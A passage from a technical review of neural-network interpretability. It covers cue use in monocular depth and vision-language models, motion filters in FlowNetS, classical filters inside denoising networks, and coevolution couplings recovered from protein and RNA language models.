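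MonoDepth still detected a car with its interior removed, but removing the bottom edge made the two sides appear as separate thin objects. The first version of the paper concluded that the network needs a strong edge where the object meets the ground. It left open whether the edge had to be dark or just contrast with the road.

For the published version, the researchers varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge across 60 backgrounds. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the estimated distance was on average within 10% of the estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge did not work, although it contrasted with the road about as much, probably because almost every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath. Adding a black shadow under the fridge and the dog made MonoDepth detect both, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

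The heuristic therefore seems to have two parts: the network treats a dark edge on the road as the bottom of an obstacle, and it estimates distance from the height of that edge in the image. Someone who knew only the second part would wrongly expect the network to detect the fridge.

### What the experiments establish

Size alone had no effect anywhere in the tested range, even at changes of only 10%, so large conflicts between cues don't explain the result. The largest changes did create such conflicts. For example, a car moved to three times its distance without shrinking looks three times too big. Landy and colleagues avoided conflicts this large in their experiments on people.

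The results with pasted cars would also fit a different rule, in which MonoDepth might estimate the road's distance from all the available cues and then give each object the distance of the road where the object touches it. On flat ground this rule gives the same answers as the position rule, but on a hill the two could differ. Some cues are also hard to separate even in principle. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) notes that a camera has to be above the ground to show the ground's texture, and that raising it introduces both linear perspective and differences in height in the image.

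Attribution would have given a less specific answer. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained a second network to choose a small set of pixels from which a depth network could nearly reproduce its original output. In KITTI scenes the chosen pixels always included the area around the vanishing point, where parallel lines such as the edges of a straight road seem to meet. The network could be using the position rule, because the vanishing point of a flat road lies on the horizon, but it could also be judging distance by how the lines converge.

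The first version of van Dijk and de Croon's paper covered only MonoDepth. The published version added three networks with different designs and training methods, and none of them responded to size alone. But all four processed driving scenes from a nearly fixed camera, so the result may not hold for indoor photographs or handheld cameras. Van Dijk and de Croon could not tell whether the heuristic came from the lack of variety in the training data or from the convolutional design.

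The position rule also predicts that a network will misjudge distance if the camera's height differs from the one it learned. If it learned a height of 1.6 m and the camera is at 2 m, a car 24 m away touches the road 60 pixels below the horizon, and the rule gives a distance of 19.2 m. Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024) report in *GVDepth* that networks trained on one driving dataset lose accuracy on another with a different camera, although the scenery changes too. Their own network estimates where each point would project onto the ground and converts this to a distance using the actual camera's height, tilt and focal length. It also estimates distance separately from object size and gives more weight to the less uncertain estimate.

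### Does the finding hold for later models?

Mortimer and Wünsche (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the pasted-car test on DPT, a transformer-based depth network. Size alone again had no effect. DPT relied less on the contact point than MonoDepth did, and it detected the fridge without a shadow. It is unclear whether the design or the training data caused these differences, because DPT had trained on a much larger collection of images before KITTI, and the version they tested still contains a convolutional network.

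Two studies of more recent depth models leave open whether these models use object size to judge distance. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) trained small networks, called probes, to extract six depth cues from the internal activity of 20 vision models. Depth Anything V2, a specialised depth model, had the best average score. Its probes scored 83.7% at locating the horizon and 83.5% at deciding which of two objects was physically larger. These scores show that the model's internal activity contains this information, but not that the model uses it to estimate distance.

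Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, tested nine depth models on computer-generated scenes, changing one aspect of a scene at a time. Accuracy varied most when they changed the focal length while moving the camera to keep the object about the same size in the image. Rolling the camera had the second-largest effect, which fits the incomplete correction in the older networks. Resizing the object had one of the smallest effects, but this did not test the size rule, because they moved the camera so that the object covered exactly the same pixels. They also rescaled each model's estimates to fit the object's true depths before measuring the error, so a wrong overall distance would not have counted as an error.

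The clearest evidence that size can matter comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven of them which of two objects was closer. In rendered scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time when size and vertical position both agreed with the true depth. Its accuracy fell to 50.2% when size was misleading and to 42.8% when vertical position was. Position had the larger effect in eight of the eleven models. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) also found that both cues mislead such models. Vision-language models therefore rely on vertical position as driving networks do, but they also use size, which driving networks ignore.

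Zou and Marttinen's results also show why a successful probe is weak evidence that the model relies on the information the probe detects. In the scenes with misleading vertical positions, they could read the correct depth order from Qwen's internal activity 99.0% of the time, but Qwen answered correctly only 42.8% of the time. Strengthening this signal raised the accuracy to 71.4%, so the signal can influence the answer. The same change had much less effect on some other models.

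The strongest models may use height in the image more selectively. *CueClash* (2026) reports that when frontier models make errors, they tend to choose the lower object as the closer one. But in a small test with objects on pedestals and stacks, where this cue gave the wrong answer, two models answered all 16 questions correctly and a third answered 15. Evidently the models do not follow height in the image when they can see what supports the objects.

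### Motion filters in FlowNetS

In *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?* (2020), de Jong, Paredes-Vallés and de Croon used artificial inputs to study a network's internal units instead of its output. The network, FlowNetS, takes two video frames and estimates optical flow, the apparent motion at each point in the image. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers show animals moving striped patterns and record which patterns make a neuron respond.

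Neurons in the visual cortex often behave like Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width moving in a particular direction at a particular speed. A Gabor filter is a moving wave multiplied by a bell-shaped window:

cos(2π(Fx − qt) + φ) × exp(−½(x²/σx² + y²/σy² + t²/σt²)).

Here x is the position along the direction of motion, y is the position across it, and t is time. F is the number of waves per pixel, q is the number of waves that pass per frame, φ is the phase, and the σs set the size of the window. The preferred speed is q/F, so a filter with F = 1/400 and q = 0.25 responds most strongly to stripes that move 100 pixels per frame.

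For each of the 1,024 filters in the network's deepest encoding layer, de Jong and colleagues searched for the moving wave that produced the largest response. They then varied the wave's direction, width and timing separately and fitted a Gabor filter to the results. The waves produced responses in 592 filters, and the Gabor fits described most of these well. The typical filter responded to a range of directions 52 degrees wide, compared with 65 degrees for neurons in macaques. Many filters preferred stripes about 200 pixels wide. The cause is uncertain, because 200 pixels was the average size of the chairs in the training images but also about half the width of the area each filter covers.

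De Jong and colleagues showed that a filter for expanding patterns would produce the same bell-shaped responses in their test, so a good fit does not prove that a filter detects straight-line motion. When they tried other patterns, about 15% of the active filters responded more strongly to expanding waves than to any wave moving in a straight line, and about 45% responded more strongly to rotating ones. The figure for rotation may be too high, because the outer parts of a rotating pattern move very fast.

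Unlike the pasted cars, the striped patterns are outside the training distribution, so the filters might respond differently to ordinary scenes. The filters probably matter, because the network converts this layer's activity directly into its first rough estimate of motion. A stronger test would replace the learned filters with the fitted Gabor filters and check whether the network's estimates stay the same.

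## Classical image filters inside denoising networks

Engineers were removing noise from images long before neural networks, so researchers can compare a trained denoiser with methods whose rules they know exactly. The comparison is unusually direct because a denoiser outputs an image. Each row of its Jacobian is therefore a list of pixel weights, the same form engineers use to describe their own filters.

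The noisy image is y = x + n, where x is the clean image and n is random noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 unless stated otherwise.

### Four engineered methods

The Wiener filter splits an image into components, such as waves of different widths, and multiplies each by

S / (S + σ²),

where S is the component's average squared strength in clean images. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* gives the matrix form, Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the clean pixels. A strong component with S = 900 keeps 90% of its size when σ is 10 and 50% when σ is 30. Fine detail with S = 100 keeps 50% and then 10%. Suppressing fine detail amounts to averaging over a larger area, so the filter widens as the noise increases. It treats every position alike and therefore blurs edges.

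The bilateral filter avoids this by also comparing grey values. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average, in which another pixel has the weight

exp(−distance² / 2σs²) × exp(−grey difference² / 2σt²),

divided by the sum of all the weights. If σt is 43, a pixel that differs by 100 grey levels gets only 7% of the weight of an equally distant pixel with the same grey value. The filter therefore averages mostly over pixels on the same side of an edge.

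Wavelet thresholding rewrites the image as a sum of small patterns of different sizes and positions, each multiplied by a coefficient. A photograph can be represented with only a few large coefficients, while noise spreads evenly over all the coefficients. The method sets coefficients with magnitudes below a threshold to zero, then converts the result back into an image. With a threshold of 15, the coefficients (50, 3, −40, −2) become (50, 0, −40, 0).

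Video offers more pixels to average, but objects move between frames. Motion compensation estimates the optical flow, shifts neighbouring frames to line up with the current one, and averages the aligned frames.

### Denoisers without biases

Mohan and colleagues removed the biases from denoising networks because the biases were causing errors. An ordinary network trained on noise levels up to 10 performed very poorly at 90. The net offset from its biases was small within the training range but became much larger outside it. The same network without biases worked well both within the training range and at 90.

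Removing the biases also makes the output exactly A y, where A is the Jacobian at y. For example, the earlier two-unit network without its bias is f = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2). At (2, 0.5) both units are on, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the output is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 = 2, with no offset. Doubling both inputs keeps the same units on, so the output doubles too.

The scaling property depends on every operation in the network. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) reports that a single layer normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's values, raises the error in this property by four orders of magnitude.

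Since the formula A y would hold even with random weights, the evidence that a network has learned to filter images comes from what the rows look like after training. Mohan and colleagues found that the rows

- sum to about 1, so each output pixel is a weighted average, although some weights are negative;
- spread over uniform areas but stop at edges;
- widen as the noise increases.

The widening matches the Wiener filter, and the adaptation to edges matches the bilateral filter. All four network designs they tested behaved this way.

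Later work found similar rows in other kinds of network. A row's sum is the output pixel's response when every input pixel brightens by 1, so rows that sum to 1 preserve average brightness. *JaRS* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which generate images by repeated denoising, preserve average brightness in this way at intermediate noise levels, except where they have memorised training images. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) forced the rows of a transformer to sum to exactly 1. When trained at a noise level of 25 and tested at 5, the modified transformer kept filters that followed edges. The original's filters were diffuse, which matched the excessive blur in its output.

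### Most singular values are near zero

Mohan and colleagues also computed the singular value decomposition of A for ten photographs. Most singular values were close to zero, so the network discards most possible patterns, and these look like noise. The patterns it keeps resemble features of the image, and for these the input pattern v and the output pattern u were nearly the same. The network therefore approximately projects the noisy image onto a small set of patterns, as wavelet thresholding does.

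The singular values also determine how much noise gets through. In the decomposition of A n, each term is s (v · n) u. The patterns v are perpendicular and have length 1, so each v · n has variance σ². The patterns u are perpendicular too, so the squared lengths of the terms add up. The average squared length of A n is therefore σ²d, where

d = s1² + s2² + …

Mohan and colleagues call d the effective dimension. If A kept 100 patterns at full strength and removed the rest, d would be 100.

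The denoising error is A(x + n) − x, which equals (A x − x) + A n. The first part is small because the clean image lies almost entirely within the patterns the network keeps. The total squared error is then about σ²d. Measurements on small images of 1,600 pixels showed that d falls roughly as 1/σ. Writing d = c/σ for some constant c gives

squared error ≈ σ² × c/σ = cσ.

Suppose a denoiser keeps d = 160 patterns when σ is 10. The total error is 160 × 100 = 16,000, or 10 per pixel. When σ doubles to 20, d halves to 80, and the total error is 80 × 400 = 32,000, or 20 per pixel. If the denoiser kept the same 160 patterns, its error would be 40 per pixel. The networks' measured errors followed the predicted line, even for networks trained only on noise levels up to 10.

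This is stronger evidence than the appearance of the rows, because measurements of the Jacobian correctly predicted how a different quantity, the error, would grow. But the derivation is approximate, because it treats A as fixed although A depends on the noisy image.

The patterns the network keeps at a low noise level include more than 95% of those it keeps at a higher one, so as the noise increases, the network mostly drops patterns instead of switching to new ones. Wavelet thresholding does the same as its threshold rises.

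Mohan and colleagues warn that these interpretations are "very local". A Jacobian gives the filter's weights for only one image, whereas the bilateral filter's formula gives them for every image. Predicting how the network will filter a new image would also require a rule for how A changes with the image, and the singular values do not provide one.

### The basis a denoiser learns

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, studied which patterns denoisers keep. To check first that the networks had learned something general, they trained pairs of networks on separate sets of face photographs and used each network to generate images from the same starting noise. With 100 training images or fewer, each network reproduced its own training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly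 identical new faces, so the function they had learned hardly depended on which photographs they were trained on.

The researchers found the patterns by computing the eigenvectors of the Jacobian at a noisy image. An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, the eigendecomposition is the same as the singular value decomposition. The network's Jacobian is only approximately symmetric, but the Jacobian of the best possible denoiser is exactly symmetric because it equals the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by σ². The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues therefore represent the ways the clean image could still plausibly vary.

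Displayed as images, the eigenvectors were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth regions. Waves with smaller eigenvalues had higher frequencies. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. It differs from a standard wavelet basis because its patterns change with the image.

Nobody knows the best basis for photographs, so the researchers also trained networks on artificial images whose best basis is at least approximately known. The first kind had smooth regions separated by smooth contours, with the degree of smoothness given by a number α. Bandlets, which are waves that bend to follow contours, form a near-optimal basis for these images. In this basis, the squared size of the kth largest coefficient falls as 1/k^(α+1).

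The best achievable error follows from this decay:

1. Keep only the coefficients whose squares exceed the noise variance σ². There are about M = σ^(−2/(α+1)) of them.
2. Each one lets through noise of σ², which adds Mσ² = σ^(2α/(α+1)) in total.
3. The discarded coefficients add an error of about the same size.

For α = 1, the squares are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. About ten of them exceed 0.01 when σ = 0.1, and about 20 exceed 0.0025 when σ = 0.05. Halving the noise therefore doubles the number of patterns worth keeping and halves the error. Mohan and colleagues measured the same relationships for photographs. For α = 4, the error should be proportional to σ^1.6. The networks' errors closely followed the predicted rate for each value of α, and their eigenvectors resembled bandlets with a more flexible geometry.

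A second test, on a different kind of image, checked whether the networks would use such waves even where they make denoising worse. Each image showed a disc, and the images differed in only five ways: the disc's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. When the noise is low, the best denoiser keeps only five patterns, one for each kind of variation. The network kept all five, but it also kept extra waves along the disc's edge and in the background, which let through noise that the best denoiser would have removed.

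A third test applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every face. The best possible denoiser would do as well on these images as on normal faces, since it could put the pixels back in order, remove the noise and rearrange them again. The network did much worse on the rearranged faces.

The mistakes are the most informative results, because a denoiser that found the best basis would not have kept the extra waves around the discs or denoised the rearranged faces poorly. The networks therefore seem to have a built-in bias toward patterns of this kind. Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that convolutions produce the waves and that ReLUs make them adapt to the image, but they do not define the class of patterns mathematically.

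*Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) cites Lukoianov and colleagues, who attribute the locality of diffusion models' filters mainly to correlations between pixels in the training images rather than to the network's design. The rearranged faces suggest that the design also contributes, at least for convolutional networks.

### Following moving objects in video

In *Unsupervised Deep Video Denoising*, Sheth, Mohan and colleagues (2020) trained UDVD, a network that takes five noisy video frames and denoises the middle one. It learned from noisy videos alone, by predicting each noisy pixel from the pixels around it. The researchers gave it no information about motion and no step for lining up the frames.

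Most earlier methods estimated optical flow explicitly to line up the frames, which should keep moving objects from blurring. UDVD skips this step but did about as well as DVDnet, which includes it. At a noise level of 30, UDVD's error was about 4% higher than DVDnet's on one collection of videos and 5% lower on another. On the first collection, using five frames instead of one reduced UDVD's error by about 23%, so it evidently benefited from the extra frames.

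UDVD has no biases, so the gradient of an output pixel gives one filter for each of the five frames. For a pixel on a moving skier, the filters in neighbouring frames shifted to follow the skier. Sheth and colleagues estimated motion from these shifts by computing the centre of each filter, using only its largest weights. If the centre is at column 40 in one frame and column 46 in the next, the estimated motion is six pixels to the right.

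They compared the results with those of DeepFlow, an optical flow algorithm, run on the clean video. The estimates looked similar, even when the network's input was very noisy. However, the comparison consists of pictures of arrows and gives no average error, and DeepFlow's own estimates are not perfect.

The estimates were less accurate along straight edges and in blank areas. A small part of a straight edge looks the same after it slides along its own length, and a blank wall looks the same however it moves. These errors are consistent with a network that learned only to remove noise, because averaging along an edge or over a blank wall removes noise whether or not the pixels belong to the same point on the object. FastDVDnet, which was trained on clean videos, behaved the same way.

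Sheth and colleagues conclude that the networks perform "implicit motion compensation". The gradients support this as a description of which pixels the networks average, but they do not establish that the networks compute a velocity at any stage. A network could produce the same shifts by searching nearby frames for similar patches. A video with two identical objects could help distinguish these explanations, because a network that follows motion should average along one object's path, while one that matches patches might average pixels from both objects.

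### The neural echo experiment

Wang and colleagues compared a network directly with one particular filter, the bilateral filter, whereas the comparisons so far matched networks with general features of classical filters. They trained DnCNN, a standard 17-layer denoiser, on 400 photographs converted to pure black and white, with noise of standard deviation 15. They then tested it on one 32-by-32-pixel black-and-white image with the same level of noise, and tuned the bilateral filter's two widths to minimise the filter's error on that image.

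| | Mean squared error | Typical error in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | about 225 | 15 |
| Bilateral filter | 15.46 | 3.9 |
| DnCNN | 2.08 | 1.4 |

Wang and colleagues displayed the source echo of one pixel for each method. Both echoes favoured nearby pixels with similar grey values. The network's echo seemed to depend more strongly on grey value, and they suggest that making the bilateral filter do the same could improve it. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept, not a comprehensive evaluation.

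The network and the tuned bilateral filter have different errors, so they do not compute the same function. Changing the filter's widths would not close the gap, since the researchers chose the widths that gave the lowest error.

The network's error may be lower partly because every clean image in training contained only black and white, so it could learn to push pixels towards those two values. The filter did not have this information. On this test image, just changing each pixel to black or white, whichever is closer, would make almost no errors, because the noise would have to exceed eight standard deviations to cause one. The network might combine averaging with such a rule, so its lower error is weak evidence that it averages better than the filter.

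The test image also makes different filters look alike. In an image with only two grey levels, any method that averages within regions will favour pixels with the same grey level. Non-local means, for instance, compares the patches around two pixels instead of the pixels, but inside a large uniform region it would give similar weights. A photograph with gradual shading and repeated textures would make these methods easier to tell apart.

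Another difficulty is that the network's echo gives true sensitivities, whereas the bilateral filter's echo holds the weights fixed. Holding them fixed can give the wrong sign, as with the attention layer. Suppose the filter ignores distance and averages a pixel of value 100 with one other pixel of value 200. With σt = 43, the other pixel has a weight of 0.063 and the output is 106.27. Raising that pixel to 201 reduces its weight and lowers the output to 106.02, so the actual sensitivity is about −0.25, not 0.063. A fairer comparison would differentiate the bilateral filter too. It might also explain some of the negative weights in networks' rows, which a bilateral filter's own weights can't match.

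### Sharing a principle and implementing an algorithm

A network shares a principle with an algorithm if its output depends on the same features in broadly the same way. For example, a denoiser that gives more weight to nearby, similar pixels shares a principle with the bilateral filter. To implement the algorithm, a network would have to compute nearly the same function and, under a stricter definition, follow the same steps. Wang and colleagues' results support the claim of a shared principle for one image, but not the claim that the network implements the algorithm.

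A principle shared by a network and a classical filter can be weak evidence about how the network works, because the task may allow few alternatives. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) argues that any reasonably capable denoiser should be able to use pixels at least as far away as the Wiener filter does. Almost any good denoiser should therefore have rows that widen with noise.

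Two denoisers can also have similar errors while computing different functions. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compares three image generators trained on the same collection. It finds the leading eigenvectors by repeatedly adding a small pattern to the noisy image, subtracting the original output from the new one, and using the difference as the next pattern. The models' denoising errors were almost indistinguishable, but the better generators had larger eigenvalues, so their outputs responded more strongly to small changes in the input.

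A much closer link between a network and a classical method comes from Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*. They studied networks trained on a single noisy image, which produce a clean version if training stops early enough. They proved that, as the number of channels in each layer grows towards infinity, training by gradient descent becomes identical to an older method called twicing:

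new estimate = old estimate + W (noisy image − old estimate).

When the network's input is the noisy image, W is a fixed filter that averages pixels with similar surroundings. The network's design determines how W measures similarity, so the researchers could compute W without any training. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.5 in W regains 50%, 75% and then 87.5% of its strength over three steps, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.01 regains about 3%. Stopping early therefore keeps the strong patterns and leaves out most of the noise.

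The theory also predicted that the method would fail if the network's input was random noise instead of the noisy image, because W would then contain no information about the picture. With random noise as input, the computed filter and a simple network trained by gradient descent both scored 15.2 decibels. With the noisy image, they scored 28.3 and 27.5 respectively. Higher is better, and every 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller error.

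Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, breaks the equivalence because it changes the filter during training. With random noise as input, Adam raised the simple network's score to 19.6 and a more elaborate network's from 16.5 to 28.3. The claim that these networks implement twicing therefore holds only for a particular training method.

No comparable result covers ordinary denoisers trained on many images. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) describes the way standard diffusion networks build eigenvectors that follow contours as something that "remains a black box". The paper explains the process in a simpler model, where each column of an internal Jacobian sums the contributions of a signal as it spreads repeatedly between active units. The simpler model's eigenvectors also follow contours, but standard networks may build theirs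 differently.

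## Coevolution statistics inside protein language models

The rows of a denoiser's Jacobian have the same form as a classical filter's weights. Similarly, a table of a protein language model's responses to substitutions has the same form as the parameters of a Potts model, an older statistical method for predicting which parts of a protein touch. Many researchers have taken the language models' accurate predictions as evidence that the models learned the same statistics. A 2026 test refutes one version of that claim.

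### Why amino acids in contact change together

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 kinds, each written as a letter. The chain folds, so two amino acids far apart along it can end up in contact. If a mutation replaces one with a larger amino acid, the protein may keep its shape only if the other becomes smaller. Positions in contact therefore tend to change together over evolution, which biologists call coevolution.

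To detect this, biologists line up the sequences of related proteins, known as a family, in a table called an alignment. Each row is a protein and each column is a position. Let f_i(a) be the fraction of rows with letter a in column i, and f_ij(a, b) the fraction with a in column i and b in column j. The correlation is

c_ij(a, b) = f_ij(a, b) − f_i(a) × f_j(b).

If half the rows have K in column 10, half have E in column 50, and 40% have both, the correlation is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

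Correlated positions do not always touch. If A touches C and C touches B, then A and B will also be correlated. Ekeberg, Lövkvist and colleagues (2012), in *Improved contact prediction in proteins*, separate direct from indirect correlation with a Potts model, which gives every possible sequence the probability

P = (1/Z) × exp( the sum of h_i(σ_i) over all positions + the sum of J_ij(σ_i, σ_j) over all pairs ).

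Here σ_i is the letter at position i, h_i is that position's preference for each letter, and J_ij is a table of couplings between the letters at positions i and j. Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Fitting the model means choosing h and J so that the model reproduces the letter and pair frequencies in the alignment. Positions A and B need no direct coupling if their couplings to C already explain their correlation.

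An exact fit is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible sequence. With 20 amino acids and a symbol for gaps in the alignment, a protein of 100 positions has about 10^132 of them. One approximation puts all the correlations in a matrix and uses the negative of its inverse as the couplings. A simplified case with one number per position shows the effect:

| Pair | Correlation | Coupling |
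|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| C and B | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 |

Another approximation, pseudolikelihood, fits the probability of each letter given the rest of its sequence, which requires a sum over only 21 letters. Ekeberg and colleagues found that it predicted contacts considerably better than the inverse matrix did.

### The categorical Jacobian

A protein language model trains on millions of separate sequences without alignments. It learns to predict hidden letters in each sequence from the remaining ones. Meta's ESM-2 models, the best-studied family, have between 8 million and 15 billion parameters.

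Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, introduced the categorical Jacobian to extract couplings from such models. Like in silico mutagenesis of DNA, it tries every single substitution, but it records the response at every position:

1. Run the model on the original sequence and record its logits, one for each of the 20 amino acids at each position.
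2. Replace the amino acid at position i with a, run the model again and subtract the original logits. The change in the logit of amino acid b at position j is the entry J[i, a, j, b]. Do this for every i and every a.
3. Centre the table by subtracting averages, so that the entries for each pair of positions average zero over a and over b.
4. Make it symmetric by averaging J[i, a, j, b] with J[j, b, i, a], because a contact has no direction.
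5. For each pair of positions, square the 400 entries, add them and take the square root. This is the Frobenius norm, and it gives one score per pair.
6. Apply the average product correction. From each score, subtract the average score of position i times the average score of position j, divided by the average of all scores.

For a protein of 100 amino acids, the method takes 1,901 runs and produces a table of four million entries. The last step lowers scores that are high only because a position affects everything. If position i averages 2, position j averages 3 and the overall average is 1.5, the correction is 2 × 3 / 1.5 = 4, so a score of 5 becomes 1.

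The method recovers a Potts model's couplings when applied to it. The logit of b at position j is h_j(b) plus the sum of the couplings J_ij(σ_i, b) from all the other positions. Changing position i from w to a therefore changes the logit by J_ij(a, b) − J_ij(w, b). The second term is the same for every a, so centring removes it. The resulting table is the same for every input sequence, whereas ESM-2's table describes its behaviour only at the sequence tested.

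ESM-2 also differs from a Potts model in how it responds to small changes. Each amino acid enters the network as 20 numbers, a single 1 and nineteen 0s. In a Potts model, a small change to these numbers gives the same couplings as a full substitution. Zhang and colleagues found that small changes hardly affected ESM-2's output, and that contact predictions were most accurate with full substitutions. An ordinary Jacobian would therefore have missed much of what the model had learned about contacts.

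### How well the two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 on 1,431 proteins with known structures. For a protein of length L, they took the L/2 highest-scoring pairs more than 24 positions apart and counted how many were real contacts. On average, 80% of the pairs picked by the categorical Jacobian were real contacts, compared with 67% for the inverse matrix fitted to an alignment of each family. ESM-2's contact head, a small add-on trained on known structures, reached 87%.

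Zhang and colleagues also compared the couplings from ESM-2 and the older method directly, because similar accuracy would not have shown that the two use the same statistics. The correlation between the two sets of couplings increased with the size of the language model, levelling off at around 150 million parameters. For one ribosomal protein, they report a rank correlation of 0.61, which is too high to be a coincidence but far from exact agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from the alignments, which do not contain every pair of letters and so cannot provide every coupling.

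### How much of the sequence a prediction needs

ESM-2 receives only one sequence, so any family statistics it uses must be stored in its weights. Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations of how it predicts contacts. It might have learned the physics of folding, it might identify the protein's whole family and retrieve that family's contacts, or it might retrieve pairs of shorter segments that tend to touch.

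Zhang and colleagues reject the first explanation partly because ESM-2's accuracy depends strongly on how many related sequences were in its training data. They also tested 18 shortened proteins, which cells can produce by leaving out a piece from the middle of a folded region. For a form of human myoglobin that lacks two helices, ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, predicted almost the same shape for the rest of the protein as in the full version. The typical deviation was 0.81 Å, less than the width of an atom. That shape is physically unlikely because it exposes water-repelling amino acids that the missing helices would have covered. However, they had no measured structures of the shortened proteins to confirm the errors.

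To compare the other two explanations, they hid a whole sequence except for two segments of 11 amino acids that ESM-2 had predicted to touch. They then revealed more amino acids on the outer side of each segment until the contact head predicted the contact again.

| Distance between segments | Amino acids revealed beside each segment when half the pairs had recovered | Recovered pairs in which one more amino acid restored most of the prediction |
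|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 82% |
| 50 to 100 | 22 | 76% |
| over 100 | 30 | 64% |

In the starch-binding protein SusD, for example, the model predicted no contact between two helices when 13 amino acids were revealed on each side, and the full contact when 14 were. Revealing neighbouring amino acids was 2.5 to 3 times as effective as revealing the same number at random positions. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the segment explanation, since clues to the protein's family should be spread across the whole protein. They acknowledge that a continuous stretch might also be enough to identify the family.

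Later work suggests that recognising the family does play a part. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, studied two proteins in which revealing a few more amino acids restored the model's prediction of a contact. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, and replaced individual features with their values from just before the contact reappeared. Some early features responded to short patterns, such as an isoleucine two positions further on. Later features, which depended on the early ones, responded to particular protein families or domains (the units that make up proteins). Of 23 features that seemed to detect a domain, 18 separated proteins with that domain from other proteins almost perfectly.

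This is consistent with a network that recognises a domain from local patterns and then predicts its contacts. But Nainani and colleagues examined only two proteins. For the second protein, the activity that the features did not capture at one layer was enough on its own to keep about 69% of the contact prediction.

### Contacts in the attention weights

The categorical Jacobian is slow to compute, but *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) shows that contacts can be predicted from a single run of the model. Each attention head in a transformer computes a weight for every pair of positions. Thorstenson ranked the heads of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 by how well their weights matched the known contacts of ten proteins, then averaged the weights of the best ten heads. On new proteins, this method was more accurate than the categorical Jacobian and hundreds of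 times faster. Adding the Jacobian's scores to the average did not improve the predictions.

The earlier experiment with beer reviews showed that attention weights can miss the words a network relies on. This problem does not affect Thorstenson's result, which shows only that the weights contain information about contacts, not that ESM-2's predictions of hidden letters depend on these ten heads.

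The same study also tested ESM-2 on proteins that were probably not in its training data. Thorstenson began with 553 structures published after the training data were collected and discarded every protein with a close relative in a large sequence database. This left 56, of which 39 were long enough to use. Thorstenson used ten of them to choose the heads and the other 29 to test those heads.

| Method | Share of predicted contacts that were real |
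|---|---|
| Average of ten heads | 45.9% |
| Best single head | 39.6% |
| Categorical Jacobian | 36.9% |

On 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' collection, the categorical Jacobian had scored 73.3%. Its accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points on the unfamiliar proteins, and the averaged heads' accuracy fell by about 30. Thorstenson treats these figures as upper limits on the effect of familiarity, because the new proteins may be harder. Contacts are also measured between different atoms in the two sets.

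A large fall is expected if ESM-2 stores statistics about protein families. A Potts model would also do poorly on these proteins, because it needs an alignment of many relatives. The fall is therefore weak evidence against the view that ESM-2 learned coevolution, but it shows that benchmarks of familiar proteins overstate how well the model does on new ones.

### Couplings in RNA models

RNA has only four letters, so the categorical Jacobian has 16 entries for each pair of positions instead of the 400 for proteins, and its scores are much noisier. In *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (2026), Teng, Qiu and colleagues therefore measure the response inside the network. Their method, REDIAL, makes every substitution and records the change in the model's embedding, the list of several hundred numbers that represents each position. It rescales these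 numbers so that a few large ones do not dominate, then combines the changes into one score per pair with a Frobenius norm, the average product correction and symmetrisation.

One 34-letter RNA folds back on itself, with small bulges that shift the pairing by two positions. Changing the letter at position 11 disturbed the embedding at its true partner, position 22, but not at position 24, which would be its partner without the bulges. For five RNAs with known long-range couplings, the maps recovered most of the couplings that a Potts model found but missed many contacts in the measured structures.

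Such a map can contain more than coevolution. Teng and colleagues compared two models on 533 RNA structures, and StructRFM matched the known contacts better than RNA-FM in almost every case. StructRFM's training hides both letters of a predicted pair together, which gives it information about structure, so its couplings could partly reflect the program that predicted the pairs.

Teng and colleagues also show why accurate structure prediction is poor evidence that a model has learned coevolution. REDIAL found no couplings in RNA-FM for a well-studied piece of HIV RNA, yet RhoFold+, a structure predictor built on RNA-FM, predicted its structure correctly. Many measured structures of this RNA are publicly available. For another RNA with no published structure, RhoFold+ predicted an unfolded strand, although earlier experiments indicated that this RNA folds. They conclude that RhoFold+ had memorised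 the HIV structure.

### Renaming the amino acids

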